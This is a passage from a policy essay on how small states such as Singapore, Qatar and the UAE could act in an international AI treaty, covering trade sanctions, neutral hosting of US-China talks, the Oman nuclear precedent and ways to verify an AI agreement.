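The trade restrictions would be the main problem for Singapore because its trade is worth about three times its GDP. Singapore would also have to oppose the United States and China, whose researchers it brings together, and developers from both countries would have little reason to attend meetings run by a government preparing sanctions against them.

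All three would gain if the treaty prevented a catastrophe, but they would gain almost as much if other countries prevented it without them. Their governments will therefore probably stay out until larger countries have joined, even if they privately agree about the danger. Before then, they could say publicly that they would sign once the EU and India did. That would be easier than signing and would give the larger states a little more reason to join.

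### Hosting talks and checks

A small state could serve as a neutral host without threatening anyone. Chatham House names Singapore, Switzerland and Britain as good hosts for emergency communication between governments if an AI-assisted cyberattack got out of control. A host could also help with a longer-term agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

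In an encouraging example from nuclear diplomacy, Oman hosted secret meetings between American and Iranian officials in 2012 and 2013, when their governments had no normal relations. The meetings helped start the negotiations that led to the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Oman had almost no power over either side, but both trusted it to pass on messages and keep quiet.

However, the larger powers negotiated the terms, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked Iran's nuclear sites. Oman could not stop the United States from leaving the agreement in 2018. It hosted new talks in 2025, but they did not prevent the war that began in February 2026.

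Verifying an AI agreement would be harder in some ways than verifying a nuclear one. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and seal equipment, but a model can be copied without anything going missing. Most checks would also have to happen in American and Chinese data centres, far from any host country.

Singapore could still provide a secure building where experts from both countries could examine a model without being able to take it away. It could also keep sealed records of declared training runs, or employ technicians approved by both sides. A trial could start with an older model that neither country considers secret, so the experts could find out whether the method works before anyone's security depends on it.

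Of the five states, Singapore seems best suited to this. Qatar has long experience as a mediator but much less expertise in testing models. The UAE has the data centres, but China would have reason to distrust a host whose leading AI company has promised to become American. But Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, and Chinese officials might prefer Geneva.

The two superpowers could also decide they do not need a host. Their leaders agreed to reopen the AI talks in Beijing, and each would probably trust its own inspectors more than anyone else's.
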